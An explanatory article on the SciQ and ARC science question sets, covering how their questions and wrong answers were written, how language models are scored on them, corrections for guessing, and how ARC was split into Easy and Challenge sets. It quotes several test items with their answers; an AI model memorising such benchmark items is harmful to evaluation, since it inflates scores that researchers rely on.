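# Science exam question datasets (SciQ and ARC) as tests of knowledge in language models

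## What SciQ and ARC are and how a language model sits such a test

SciQ and ARC are two collections of school-level multiple-choice science questions. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released SciQ in 2017 and ARC in 2018, and researchers still use both to test language models, the programs that underlie chatbots. A typical SciQ question is "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?" The options are alpha, beta, gamma and zeta decay (which does not exist), and the answer is alpha. ARC, short for the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, has an Easy Set and a Challenge Set. The Easy Set includes "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", with speed, pressure, humidity and temperature as the options. The Challenge Set includes "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", with luster, mass, weight and hardness as the options and luster as the answer.

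For SciQ, Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, paid online workers to write questions about short textbook passages. The answer to the decay question depends on its passage, which describes alpha decay as the least dangerous kind. Alpha is therefore the answer, although alpha emitters are the most harmful once inside the body. For ARC, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered questions that examiners had already written for children. They then put the questions that two simple computer methods both got wrong into the Challenge Set. About two thirds of ARC comes from one anonymous supplier, listed in the data as "Mercury", and most of the rest comes from US state tests.

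| | SciQ | ARC Easy Set | ARC Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 13,679 | 5,197 | 2,590 |
| Training portion | 11,679 | 2,251 | 1,119 |
| Validation portion | 1,000 | 570 | 299 |
| Test portion | 1,000 | 2,376 | 1,172 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 5, nearly always 4 | 3 to 5, nearly always 4 |
| School level | Elementary to introductory college | US grades 3 to 9 | US grades 3 to 9 |
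| Origin | Crowd workers, from passages in 28 textbooks | Real school tests | Real school tests |

A developer may train a system on the training portion, use the validation portion to choose settings, and report the score on the test portion. ARC is unrelated to ARC-AGI, a series of coloured-grid puzzles that, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), require no language or specialised world knowledge.

### Why researchers gave machines school tests

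The Allen Institute launched Project Aristo in 2014 to build a system that could reliably answer grade-school science questions, as a step towards systems that understand science and can reason about it. The first version scored well below 50% even on multiple-choice tests for 4th-graders, according to *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019).

Exams are a practical target because outsiders write them, anyone can understand them, and they give a graded score. The Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, gives only a pass or a fail. Exam questions also vary widely in what they demand. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a question about the number of chromosomes in a human cell, which can be answered with a single fact, with one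 about how city administrators can encourage people to save energy. The correct answer to the second is cheaper bus and subway fares, and choosing it requires some idea of why people leave their cars at home.

Schoenick and colleagues described a contest that the institute ran from October 2015 to February 2016 with Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants built software to answer 8th-grade science questions with four options each. The final test had 21,298 questions, of which 2,583 were real. The organisers generated the rest as decoys to stop anyone from answering by hand. Of 780 teams, 170 submitted a final model. Random guessing scores 25% on such a test, and a plain search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31%, and the next two teams were about a point behind.

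Linhart estimated that his system could score about 55% using search alone. The other four or five points came from the form of the questions, such as the length of an answer or whether the options were numbers, and not from any text about science. The contest questions that the institute was free to publish make up 43% of ARC.

Scores rose quickly after that. By 2019 Aristo, a system that had come to rely mainly on language models, scored 91.6% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York State's standardised 8th-grade Regents exam.

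Some researchers had doubted from the start that exams were the right target. Davis (2014), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, objected that such tests leave out whatever is obvious to people. For example, no examiner asks a thirteen-year-old whether water will spill from an upturned cup. A machine might lack this knowledge and still pass the exam. A score of 90% does not answer the objection, because the exam does not test that knowledge.

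### How a language model takes the test

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training on a very large amount of text adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Chatbots go through further stages of training. In one stage, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls instruction tuning, developers continue to train a base model on questions and commands paired with suitable responses.

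A base model may not obey an instruction to pick A, B, C or D. But it does attach a probability to any text, and that is enough to give it an exam. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose that, after the question about radioactive decay, a model gives "alpha" a probability of 0.5 and gives "decay" a probability of 0.9 when it follows "alpha". The answer "alpha decay" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If "gamma" has a probability of 0.2 and "decay" again follows with a probability of 0.9, "gamma decay" has a probability of 0.18, so the model ranks "alpha decay" higher.

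*Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes a prompt layout for ARC's Easy Set. The prompt, the text given to the model, consists of "Question:", the question itself, a new line and "Answer:". The testing program then adds each option to the prompt in turn and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. It does this once with raw probabilities and once with probabilities adjusted for length. The adjustment compensates for the fact that each extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one, so longer options tend to score lower.

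The prompt can also include worked examples, which are other questions of the same kind with their correct answers. Researchers call these "shots", so a 10-shot test has ten and a zero-shot test has none. They can change a score considerably. *Arkios* (2026), which presents a small English–Nepali model, reports results on all 2,376 test questions in the Easy Set. With ten examples, the model's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 72.5% on raw probabilities, and from 64.2% to 73.5% with the adjustment for length.

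Ten school questions are very unlikely to have taught the model the science behind 2,376 others. Jurafsky and Martin offer a likelier explanation, which is that worked examples mostly show the model what the task is and what form an answer takes. Even examples with wrong answers can help, and none of the examples change the model's parameters. The same model got all four of those percentages, which is a reason to check the prompts before comparing two models' scores.

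A model can sit a test closed-book or open-book, a distinction that *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) borrowed from the classroom. In a closed-book test the model gets the question (and, on SciQ or ARC, usually the options and perhaps some worked examples) but no other text. In an open-book test it also gets a passage or can search for one. Roberts and his colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, to answer trivia questions closed-book. On questions from quiz-league websites, its score rose from 29.1% for the version with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for the one with 11 billion. Because the model was given only the question, they took the score as a measure of how much knowledge its parameters held.

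*NanoKnow* (2026) compares the two conditions on general-knowledge questions for a family of small models. Every model did much better with a passage that contained the answer. The relative gain was smaller for larger models, which fits the idea that they already hold more of the answers.

Testers can give SciQ questions with or without the supporting passages. Welbl and colleagues left the passages out of the multiple-choice version because they thought the right passage made the question trivial. But Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "sciq"* describes a copy with a "support" field, which holds the passage for most questions. Two published SciQ scores may therefore not be comparable, since one test may have included the passages and the other left them out.

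### What a right answer can rest on

A question set used in this way is a probe. The researcher asks the model questions and infers what it knows from its answers, without looking inside it for the facts. This inference can be wrong because a model can reach the same answer in several ways.

A model can get the mineral question right in several ways. It may have stored the fact that luster is the way a mineral's surface reflects light from a sentence in its training text. In an open-book test, that sentence may be in the prompt. The model may also work out the answer from related knowledge, such as the fact that finding mass or weight takes a scale and finding hardness takes a scratch test. The options can also help. Most pupils think of mass and weight as nearly the same thing, and both cannot be right, so a pupil who has never heard of luster can rule them out and guess between the other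 two. Even a pupil who guesses at random among all four options will be right one time in four. And if the question and its answer appeared together on a web page in the training data, a model could reproduce the answer without knowing any of the science.

Clark, Etzioni and colleagues gave a similar warning about the 90% result of their own system, Aristo. Examiners design questions to test human knowledge and reasoning, and Aristo was probably using other methods, so its marks alone could not show that it had the skills a pupil would need to earn them.

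Wrong answers are also uncertain evidence of what a model knows. On the length-adjusted count, the model in *Arkios* got about 220 more Easy Set questions right with ten worked examples than with none, so it already had most of what it needed to answer some of the questions it missed without them.

### Correcting for guesses

Of all these routes, luck is the one that arithmetic can remove, at least roughly. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its accuracy a will on average be

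a = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (4a − 1)/3.

At an accuracy of 40%, k, the share of questions the model answers correctly without guessing, is 20%. Out of 100 questions, the model answers 20 this way and guesses on the other 80, getting a quarter of those (20) right. A model with k = 0 scores 25%, the chance level.

Examiners have long made this correction, which Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace to 1924. It took the form of a penalty. On a test with four options per question, each wrong answer loses a third of a mark, so the score in the example is 40 − 60/3, which is again 20. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a project that compares training texts for language models, uses the same arithmetic under the name "centered accuracy", with guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. *MoME* (2026) averages such scores over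 22 tasks, including both parts of ARC.

The correction can change how results compare. In the Kaggle contest, it lowers the winner's score from 59.3% to 45.7% and the Wikipedia search's score from 40.7% to 20.9%. This raises the ratio of the winner's score to the search's from less than 1.5 to more than 2.

The formula is crude because it assumes that a model either knows an answer outright or picks among all the options with equal chance. Kanzow and colleagues expect most human examinees to use partial knowledge when they guess. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, and guessed at random between the other two, would score 50%, which the formula would convert to full knowledge of a third of the answers.

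The formula can also underestimate knowledge. One search method that Clark, Cowhey and colleagues tried on the Challenge Set scored 20.26%, which is below chance, so the formula puts its knowledge at about minus 6%. The method had picked plausible wrong options over the right ones. The same can happen with a language model, because when the model lacks the answer, the testing program still takes the option the model rates most probable instead of guessing at random.

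Small differences in score may also be due to chance. On the Challenge Set's 1,172 test questions, the 95% margin of error around the chance score of about 25% is plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, or 3.3 after correcting for guessing. A small model that scores 27% may therefore be guessing on every question.

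## How SciQ's questions and wrong answers were written

Welbl and colleagues first tried to generate science questions by computer alone, but their programs had trouble picking suitable text, wording coherent questions and finding believable wrong answers. Leaving the whole job to paid workers was not promising either, because few of them know much science, and people who write many questions from scratch tend to fall into the same patterns. So the researchers had software propose passages and wrong answers, and workers chose from the proposals or wrote something better. The project used 175 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and cost $10,415, or about 76 cents a question.

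### From textbook to question

The 28 textbooks used to create SciQ cover biology, chemistry, earth science and physics. Fifteen came from CK-12 and five from OpenStax, both of which publish free textbooks. Two others are commercial, *Campbell Biology* and a Barron's guide to New York's 4th-grade science test. The researchers could not release passages from these two, so the version of SciQ that comes with passages has 12,252 questions instead of 13,679.

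The team had considered sources other than textbooks. Web searches for exam words such as "animal" and "food" returned too many commercial pages. Simple Wikipedia was more factual but often too specific, with details such as the length and weight of the hoatzin, a South American bird. Textbooks, by contrast, present general principles in language meant for students.

Many textbook paragraphs would still lead to poor exam questions, so the researchers wrote a filter with fifteen rules. It checked each sentence separately and accepted a paragraph if enough of its sentences passed. It rejected questions, commands, sentences with fewer than 6 or more than 18 tokens, and sentences that mentioned a graph or used words like "worksheet". It also rejected sentences with modal verbs (such as "may" or "could"), absolute words like "never", or an opening like "Nonetheless" that ties a sentence to the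 one before. These rules favour paragraphs of short, self-contained statements of fact over paragraphs that hedge or build an argument from one sentence to the next.

A worker then saw three of the surviving paragraphs, picked one, and wrote a question and its answer for 30 cents. Workers turned down all three paragraphs 12.1% of the time. Once someone had used a paragraph, the researchers did not offer it again. The researchers told workers to write a question of 6 to 30 words that made sense without the passage and tested a general principle, and not to write yes-or-no questions. The answer had to be clear from the paragraph and at most three words long, preferably shorter.

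One of the published examples asks about amines, a family of chemical compounds. Its likely source is this sentence: "Compounds containing a nitrogen atom bonded in a hydrocarbon framework are classified as amines." The sentence appears in a text from JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, which credits the text to the second edition of OpenStax's *Chemistry*. The first edition is among the 28 books. The worker changed "a nitrogen atom" to "an atom of what element", added a question mark and changed little else. The answer is "nitrogen".

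### How software suggested wrong answers

When the researchers wrote questions themselves, finding reasonable distractors took the most time. A distractor has to be false but still tempt someone who does not know the answer. It should fit the grammar of the question and be the same kind of thing as the right answer. If the answer is a chemical element, the distractors should be too. A distractor should also suit the subject, so "bingo" should not be an option in a question about animals and energy.

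Welbl and colleagues trained a program to find expressions like this. For a question q with the correct answer a\*, it gives each candidate a′ a score between 0 and 1:

score(a′) = P(a′ is a good distractor | q, a\*)

The program is a random forest made up of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the candidate, and the forest averages the trees' results. The researchers took 3,705 real exam questions from 4th and 8th grade, trained the program on four fifths of them, and used the rest to check it. The examiners' wrong options served as examples of good distractors, with an equal number of randomly drawn expressions as examples of bad ones.

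Many of the tests compare the form of a candidate with that of the right answer. They check length, spelling, part of speech, whether both are singular or both plural, whether both contain numbers or the same unit, and whether they share an ending, as "regeneration" and "exhaustion" do. Other tests concern meaning, and for these the program used GloVe and WordNet. GloVe represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. WordNet is a database that groups words under broader categories. It lists both the heart and the liver as organs, which makes "liver" a plausible wrong answer when "heart" is right.

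The program ranked 488,819 candidate wrong answers. About 400,000 were the words in GloVe, and the rest included wrong options from real exams and about 6,000 nouns from primary-school science texts. If the right answer had more than one word, the program also made new candidates by replacing one of its words.

On the questions kept back, the forest told good distractors from bad ones 94.2% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a random pick from nearly half a million expressions is usually absurd. A program can learn to reject absurdities without learning what separates a good distractor from a mediocre one. For the amines question, its six suggestions were:

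| Suggestion | Score |
|---|---|
| oxygen | 0.982 |
| hydrogen | 0.962 |
| nutrient | 0.942 |
| calcium | 0.938 |
| silicon | 0.938 |
| soil | 0.9365 |

Soil is not an element, yet it scored almost the same as silicon. Swapping words in the right answer produced stranger results. For "activation energy", the top suggestion was "conversely energy", with a score of 0.987.

People therefore had to make the final choice. Another worker was paid 20 cents to read the question, its answer and the six suggestions, and to provide three distractors. The worker could use some of the suggestions but had to write at least one distractor. The researchers added this requirement after a trial run because it made workers pay more attention and improved the distractors. In the amines question, the worker kept "hydrogen" from the suggestions.

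Over the whole dataset, the program supplied 36.1% of the distractors, a little more than one per question. Workers used its suggestions more often when the answer was short and almost never when it was very long. Welbl and colleagues believe that even poor suggestions helped, since a worker who sees what is wrong with "soil" may think of something better. They did not measure this.

### Two checks on quality

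Each worker who supplied distractors first had to decide whether the question could appear in a school science exam. The worker could mark it as ungrammatical, wrongly answered, unrelated to science or too specialised. Overall, 92.8% of the questions passed.

This check was limited because it relied on one person, who wasn't required to know the subject, and it took place before the question had distractors. Welbl and colleagues don't describe a later step in which someone checked the four finished options together for a second correct answer.

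For the other check, Welbl and colleagues paired 100 SciQ questions with 100 real exam questions and asked people which one in each pair was real. They chose correctly in 55% of cases. Assuming one judgement per pair, guessing would give between about 40% and 60% correct in 95% of such tests, so 55% does not differ significantly from chance. However, the test is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that people cannot tell the two kinds apart. If people could spot the exam question 60% of the time, a test of this size would fail to detect this nearly half the time.

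### What systems scored in 2017

The best machine score on SciQ's test questions was 80.0%, from a plain search program that looked for support for each option in a body of text. The Allen Institute's Aristo system included the same program but scored 77.4%. Another part of Aristo, which relied on hand-collected tables of facts that did not cover SciQ's topics, scored 31.8% by itself. The researchers had not retrained Aristo for SciQ and suspected that it gave the table-based part too much weight.

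They also tested two neural readers, networks trained to find an answer in a passage. The Attention Sum Reader scored 74.1% and the Gated Attention Reader 73.8%. Both had trained on SciQ and worked from passages retrieved from the search program's text collection, so a lack of information does not explain why they scored lower than the search program. The amines question suggests why search did so well. If a question keeps most of the wording of a textbook sentence, a search for that wording is likely to find the same sentence or a similar one, with the answer in it.

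The human score of 87.8% came from 13 people who answered 50 questions each and could look things up on the web. It is a poor guide to the highest possible score because these people were not necessarily good at science, and some of their "errors" may have been faults in the questions.

The researchers had a practical use in mind for SciQ, which was to train systems for real exams. They trained both readers on real exam questions alone and then on the same questions plus SciQ, and measured accuracy on other real exam questions:

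| Training questions | Attention Sum Reader | Gated Attention Reader |
|---|---|---|
| 4th-grade exams | 40.7% | 37.6% |
| 4th-grade exams and SciQ | 45.0% | 45.4% |
| 8th-grade exams | 41.2% | 41.0% |
| 8th-grade exams and SciQ | 43.0% | 44.3% |

SciQ helped in all four comparisons. It helped more with 4th-grade exams, which had only about 1,200 real training questions, than with 8th-grade exams, which had about 3,200. The number of extra questions is unlikely to be the whole reason, because accuracy fell when the team added computer-generated ones.

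SciQ was also much easier for these readers than a real exam. They scored about 74% on SciQ and at most 45.4% on exam questions, even after training on both. The gap was smaller for Aristo, which scored 77.4% on SciQ and 71.3% on real exams. A SciQ question may therefore be easier for a machine than an exam question, even when the two look alike to a person.

### Mostly a test of terms

The rules for writing SciQ questions favoured knowledge over reasoning, especially knowledge of terms, because each answer had to be stated in a single paragraph and fit into three words. According to *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), which is about generating distractors (wrong answers) automatically, SciQ questions average 14.5 tokens and distractors 1.6. *SciQ*, a documentation page for the model-testing software EvalScope, describes the dataset as a test of both scientific knowledge and reasoning.

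SciQ questions often give a definition, and the answer is the word defined. One question in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face asks for the name of organisms that get their food from outside themselves (heterotrophs). Another describes the tiny sacs at the ends of the lungs' airways and asks what they are called (alveoli), which a pupil can answer without knowing what alveoli do.

Some questions can be answered by reasoning. One asks for the word that describes all changes from a less-ordered to a more-ordered state, such as freezing. The answer is "exothermic", meaning that they release heat. A pupil who knows that melting ice absorbs heat could work out that freezing must release it. But the passage also states the answer, so a model that has memorized that sentence can answer without reasoning.

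A language model may well have stored the sentence about amines. Free textbooks are easy to find online, and their licences usually let others reuse the text. *Chapter 20 Summary*, from an online textbook by Bouvier-Brown, Shiraki and colleagues, contains the same sentence word for word. The web pages used to train a model could therefore include it several times, in almost the same words as the SciQ question.

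### Weak distractors and doubtful answers

A pupil does not always need to know the term, because some distractors are easy to dismiss. One option for "Bones are part of which body system?" is "hard system", and one for the alveoli question is "testes". Another question asks for the two types of carbohydrates and offers "simple and complex", "simple and thermal", "simple and nuclear" and "simple and structural". A pupil may pick the right pair simply because complex is the opposite of simple. The three wrong pairs look like products of the program's word swapping, though a worker could also have written them.

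Sun and Wang (2024), in *Constructing Cloze Questions Generatively*, found that about 94% of SciQ's one-word distractors belong to the same WordNet group as the right answer, so most are at least roughly the right kind of thing. But the groups are very broad. WordNet has only 26 for all English nouns, and a single group covers the parts of the body.

Sun and Wang also built their own distractor generator and compared its output with existing distractors. Three people with experience of teaching and writing exams rated both kinds without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 2, the existing distractors averaged 1.60 for plausibility and the generated ones 1.75. For a question asking what biologists who study fungi are called, the existing distractors included "egyptologists" and "musicologists".

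The ratings are weak evidence against SciQ. Only 1,176 of the 2,880 questions with one-word answers were from SciQ, and most of the difference came from one judge, who gave the existing distractors an average of 1.20. For the other two judges together, the averages were 1.79 and 1.81.

A doubtful answer key is more serious than a weak distractor, because a model can lose a mark for a defensible answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates ambiguous questions, which have more than one defensible answer, from questions whose official answer is wrong. Some SciQ questions are ambiguous. One on Hugging Face is "What works through chemical reactions that change the rock?" The official answer is "chemical weathering", but another option, "chemical breakdown", is hard to call false.

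Other faults come from the textbooks. SciQ's first training question is about what type of organism people commonly use to make foods such as cheese and yogurt, and the official answer is "mesophilic organisms". According to the accompanying passage, these grow best between 25°C and 40°C and are used to make yogurt. However, the standard yogurt bacteria grow best at higher temperatures, and dairy scientists class them as thermophilic. A worker checking the question against the textbook would not have found this error. A well-informed model would probably still choose the official answer, because no other option is better.

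It is unclear how common such faults are in SciQ. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports mislabelled or badly written questions in fifteen other widely used test sets. In one arithmetic problem, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question is how many he brought, and the official answer is 9. Every ten wrong official answers among SciQ's 1,000 test questions would lower the score of a model that knew all the material by up to one percentage point. That matters little when models score around 60%, but a good deal when comparing two that score in the high nineties.

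SciQ may also contain near-duplicate questions. The researchers used each paragraph only once, but their books overlap. CK-12 alone supplied three general biology textbooks and two on life science for middle schools, and similar paragraphs in different books could have led to almost the same question. Because the team shuffled all the questions before splitting them, one version could have ended up in the training set and another in the test set. In that case, training on SciQ would have exposed a system to near-copies of some test questions.

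## How ARC was divided into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues spent several months finding ARC's questions because most exam boards release few practice tests. As in the Kaggle contest, plain search could answer a good share of them. The researchers argued that simple methods dominate the total score on such a collection, and that people keep refining those methods instead of working on the questions they get wrong. So they filtered the questions with two such methods, a search solver and an association solver.

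### Where the questions came from

ARC lists 21 sources, including the anonymous supplier "Mercury" and tests from sixteen US states. Another 211 questions come from TIMSS, an international study that compares pupils' mathematics and science across countries.

| Source | Questions | Share placed in the Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 5,128 | 34% |
| Massachusetts state test | 632 | 35% |
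| New York Regents | 525 | 20% |
| TIMSS | 211 | 28% |
| All others | 1,291 | 34% |
| Whole of ARC | 7,787 | 33% |

The two solvers did unusually well on the Regents questions, and only a fifth of these ended up in the Challenge Set. One possible reason is that New York puts its past exams online, so the web text the solvers searched may have included pages about them. The Regents questions may also be plainer.

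ARC has no questions that include diagrams or ask for a written answer, so it leaves out much of a real exam. In their 2019 overview of Aristo, Clark and colleagues estimate that multiple-choice questions without diagrams make up about 45% of the 4th-grade Regents science exam and 25% of the 8th-grade one.

The examiners also assigned each question a school grade, from 3 to 9, or roughly ages 8 to 13.

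| Grade | Challenge Set | Easy Set | Share of the grade's questions in the Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94 (3.6%) | 176 (3.4%) | 35% |
| 4 | 233 (9.0%) | 591 (11.4%) | 28% |
| 5 | 506 (19.5%) | 1,101 (21.2%) | 31% |
| 6 | 84 (3.2%) | 179 (3.4%) | 32% |
| 7 | 372 (14.4%) | 557 (10.7%) | 40% |
| 8 | 1,072 (41.4%) | 2,139 (41.2%) | 33% |
| 9 | 229 (8.8%) | 454 (8.7%) | 34% |

The Easy Set and the Challenge Set have nearly the same spread of grade levels. The average grade is 6.75 in the Challenge Set and 6.65 in the Easy Set, and a question for 3rd-graders was about as likely to be in the Challenge Set as one for 9th-graders. The sets differ more in the length of their answer options, which average 4.9 words in the Challenge Set and 3.7 in the Easy Set.

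### The search solver

Two years earlier, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2016) had built both solvers into a larger system for taking 4th-grade exams, described in *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions*.

The search solver looks for a sentence that states the answer. For the question "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", it sends four queries to a search engine, each combining the question with one option (speed, pressure, humidity or temperature). The engine scores sentences by how well their words match the query. For each option, the solver takes the highest-scoring sentence that shares at least one meaningful word with the question and at least one with the option. It then picks the option whose sentence scored highest.

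The sentences come from web pages gathered by a crawler. *Leveraging Term Banks for Answering Complex Questions* (Turney, 2017) puts the collection at 280 gigabytes, or about 50 billion tokens. After removing the page formatting and keeping only English, the institute had 1.75 billion sentences.

Before anyone had split the questions into easy and hard, Turney also tested plain search over this text on 2,969 elementary and middle school questions. It scored 49.1%, close to the search solver's score of about 50% on the combined test portions of ARC's Easy Set and Challenge Set.

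### The association solver

The association solver uses the same web text but does not need any single sentence to contain the answer. It asks whether the words of an option tend to turn up near the words of the question. The measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) × p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding the expressions x and y in the text, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding them close together, which for ARC means within ten words. If the two expressions were unrelated, p(x, y) would be about p(x) × p(y), so the ratio would be about 1 and its logarithm about 0. The more often they occur together beyond what chance predicts, the higher the PMI.

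Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, introduced this use of the measure in 1989 and give counts that make it easy to follow. In 15 million words of news-agency text, "doctors" appeared 1,105 times and "nurses" 241 times. If the words were scattered at random, the expected number of times that "nurses" directly followed "doctors" would be

1,105 × 241 / 15,000,000 ≈ 0.018.

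Church and Hanks counted 30 cases in which "nurses" came after "doctors" within a span of five words. Dividing 30 by 0.018, the number expected by chance, gives a ratio of about 1,700, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 10.7. Church and Hanks did not correct for the four places the second word can appear in a five-word span, which add 2 to the score. The word "a" came before "doctors" more often, 41 times, but "a" is so common that the score was only 0.95. The measure is unreliable for rare pairs, so they ignored any pair that occurred five times or fewer.

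Turney had already used PMI in *Mining the Web for Synonyms*, calculating it from web search engine counts to answer 80 synonym questions from TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. The ARC solver compares longer texts, so it breaks the question and each option into single words, runs of two or three words, and pairs of words with a gap between them. It then calculates the PMI of every piece of the question with every piece of the option and averages the results.

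To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose the question has only two pieces, "barometer" and "air". Their PMI scores with "pressure" are 9 and 5, which average 7, and their scores with "humidity" are 8 and 4, which average 6. The solver therefore selects "pressure".

### How the solvers sorted the questions

Both solvers answered the barometer question correctly. The search solver found several sentences that almost stated the answer, such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer." The association solver found that "pressure" occurs unusually often near both "barometer" and "air". One correct answer would have been enough to put the question in the Easy Set.

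Both solvers failed on a question asking which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but the web text had no sentence resembling "a material's luster can be determined by looking at it". A textbook is more likely to explain that luster is the way a surface reflects light, which shares few words with the question. A sentence about determining a mineral's hardness with a scratch test would match the question better and point to a wrong option. The association solver had a similar problem, because "mineral" often appears near "hardness" and "mass".

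Another Challenge question is about a student whose bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The right answer is "less friction", and one of the wrong ones is "more friction". Both solvers might connect roads with friction, but to choose between these two answers they would have to rely on "less" and "more", which occur near almost any other word.

Parts of a question that have nothing to do with the science can also contain misleading words. *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?* (Clark and Etzioni, 2016) discusses a question about fourth graders choosing a surface for a roller-skate race. The right answer is blacktop, but "sand" often occurs near "surface", "grass" near "race", and "gravel" near "graders", because a grader is also a machine for levelling roads.

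On the Easy Set's test questions, the search solver scored 74.5% and the association solver 77.8%. Since at least one solver got each question right, both must have been right on about 52%. Only one solver got the other 48% right, which was enough for them to count as "easy".

The search solver scored 1.0% on the Challenge Set and the association solver 2.0%. These scores are above zero because the researchers left in questions where a solver rated the correct option equal to one or more others. The solver received part of a point for these questions, or half a point if two options tied.

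### What other systems scored in 2018

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues then tested seven more systems on both sets:

| System | What it does | Easy Set | Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search solver with different text | Searches 14 million science sentences instead of the large web collection | 62.6% | 20.3% |
| TupleInference | Breaks retrieved sentences into short facts and matches them to the question | 60.8% | 23.8% |
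| DGEM | Judges whether a retrieved sentence implies that an option is right | 59.0% | 27.1% |
| DecompAttn | Does the same with a different neural network | 58.3% | 24.3% |
| DGEM-OpenIE | A version of DGEM built with freely available tools | 57.5% | 26.4% |
| BiDAF | Picks out an answer from retrieved sentences and finds the option most like it | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| TableILP | Links facts from tables of science knowledge | 36.2% | 27.0% |
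| Random guessing | | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Six of the seven scored between 50% and 63% on the Easy Set. On the Challenge Set, none scored significantly above chance, since even DGEM's 27.1% is within the 2.5-point margin of error. This was a striking result for DecompAttn and BiDAF, which were adapted from neural networks that were close to the best of their time on well-known tests of reading and inference.

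The systems were less varied than they appear in the table, however. All except TableILP begin with a simple search for relevant sentences and work only with what it returns. DGEM and DecompAttn, for example, received the eight best-matching sentences for each question, and BiDAF read the same ones. Such a search favours sentences that closely resemble the question, so it tends to miss two sentences that each match only part of the question but together explain the answer. The filter had already removed every question on which the best-matching sentence in the web collection pointed to the right option. The remaining questions were ones on which such searches tend to go wrong, and a system that is better at interpreting sentences cannot make up for being given the wrong ones.

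The same thing happened with OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions released the same year with a similar filter. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), the paper that introduced it, points out that existing science systems used sources and search methods close to those of a solver guaranteed to fail, which limited how well they could do.

TableILP is an exception because it uses tables instead of searching sentences. Its tables cover little of the material, which explains its low score on the Easy Set, but it still scored nine points higher there than on the Challenge Set. This suggests that the Challenge questions were harder even for a system with a different source of knowledge, though TableILP's limited coverage makes the evidence weak.

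Scores on the Challenge Set later rose above chance. By 2019 Aristo included solvers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and these did better than its search and association solvers on the Challenge Set and the other exams. They also used retrieved sentences, but they drew on what the models had learned from their training text as well.

### What "Challenge" means

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues acknowledged that their definition only approximates the ordinary idea of a hard question. Strictly, a question meets it if two programs failed to answer it correctly using one collection of text. Some Challenge questions ask for a basic fact, such as which element makes up most of the air we breathe. The answer is nitrogen, but one of the options is oxygen, a word that probably appears near "breathe" much more often. Another question asks what a worldwide increase in temperature is called,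 and the answer is global warming.

Whether a question is classed as Easy or Challenge can depend on the text the search solver uses. When the researchers gave the solver the 14 million science sentences that they released with ARC, its score on the Challenge Set rose from 1% to 20%. That is no better than guessing, but even a lucky correct answer keeps a question out of the Challenge Set. Had they used this smaller collection from the start, about 240 of the 1,172 test questions in the Challenge Set would have gone into the Easy Set, and some Easy questions would have gone into the Challenge Set.

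The filter also makes the gap between scores on the two sets wider for the search solver than it would be for a solver that had no part in defining them. With the smaller collection, the search solver scores about 49% on all the test questions, but 63% on the Easy Set and 20% on the Challenge Set. The gap is partly due to the solver's tendency to get the same questions right and wrong as its earlier version.

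Lucky guesses can put many questions in the Easy Set. If two programs guess independently on a question with four options, each is wrong with a probability of 0.75, so both are wrong with a probability of 0.75² = 0.5625, or about 56%. At least one program would guess correctly on the other 44% of such questions, which would put them in the Easy Set.

If all 2,590 Challenge questions had been sorted by guesses like these, they would be the 56% that both solvers got wrong from a pool of about 4,600, and the remaining 2,000 or so would make up 39% of the Easy Set. The real share is probably lower, because the solvers do not guess at random and they use the same text, so the same misleading words can lead both to a wrong answer. But some questions in the Easy Set must be there by luck, and they may be just as demanding as those in the Challenge Set.

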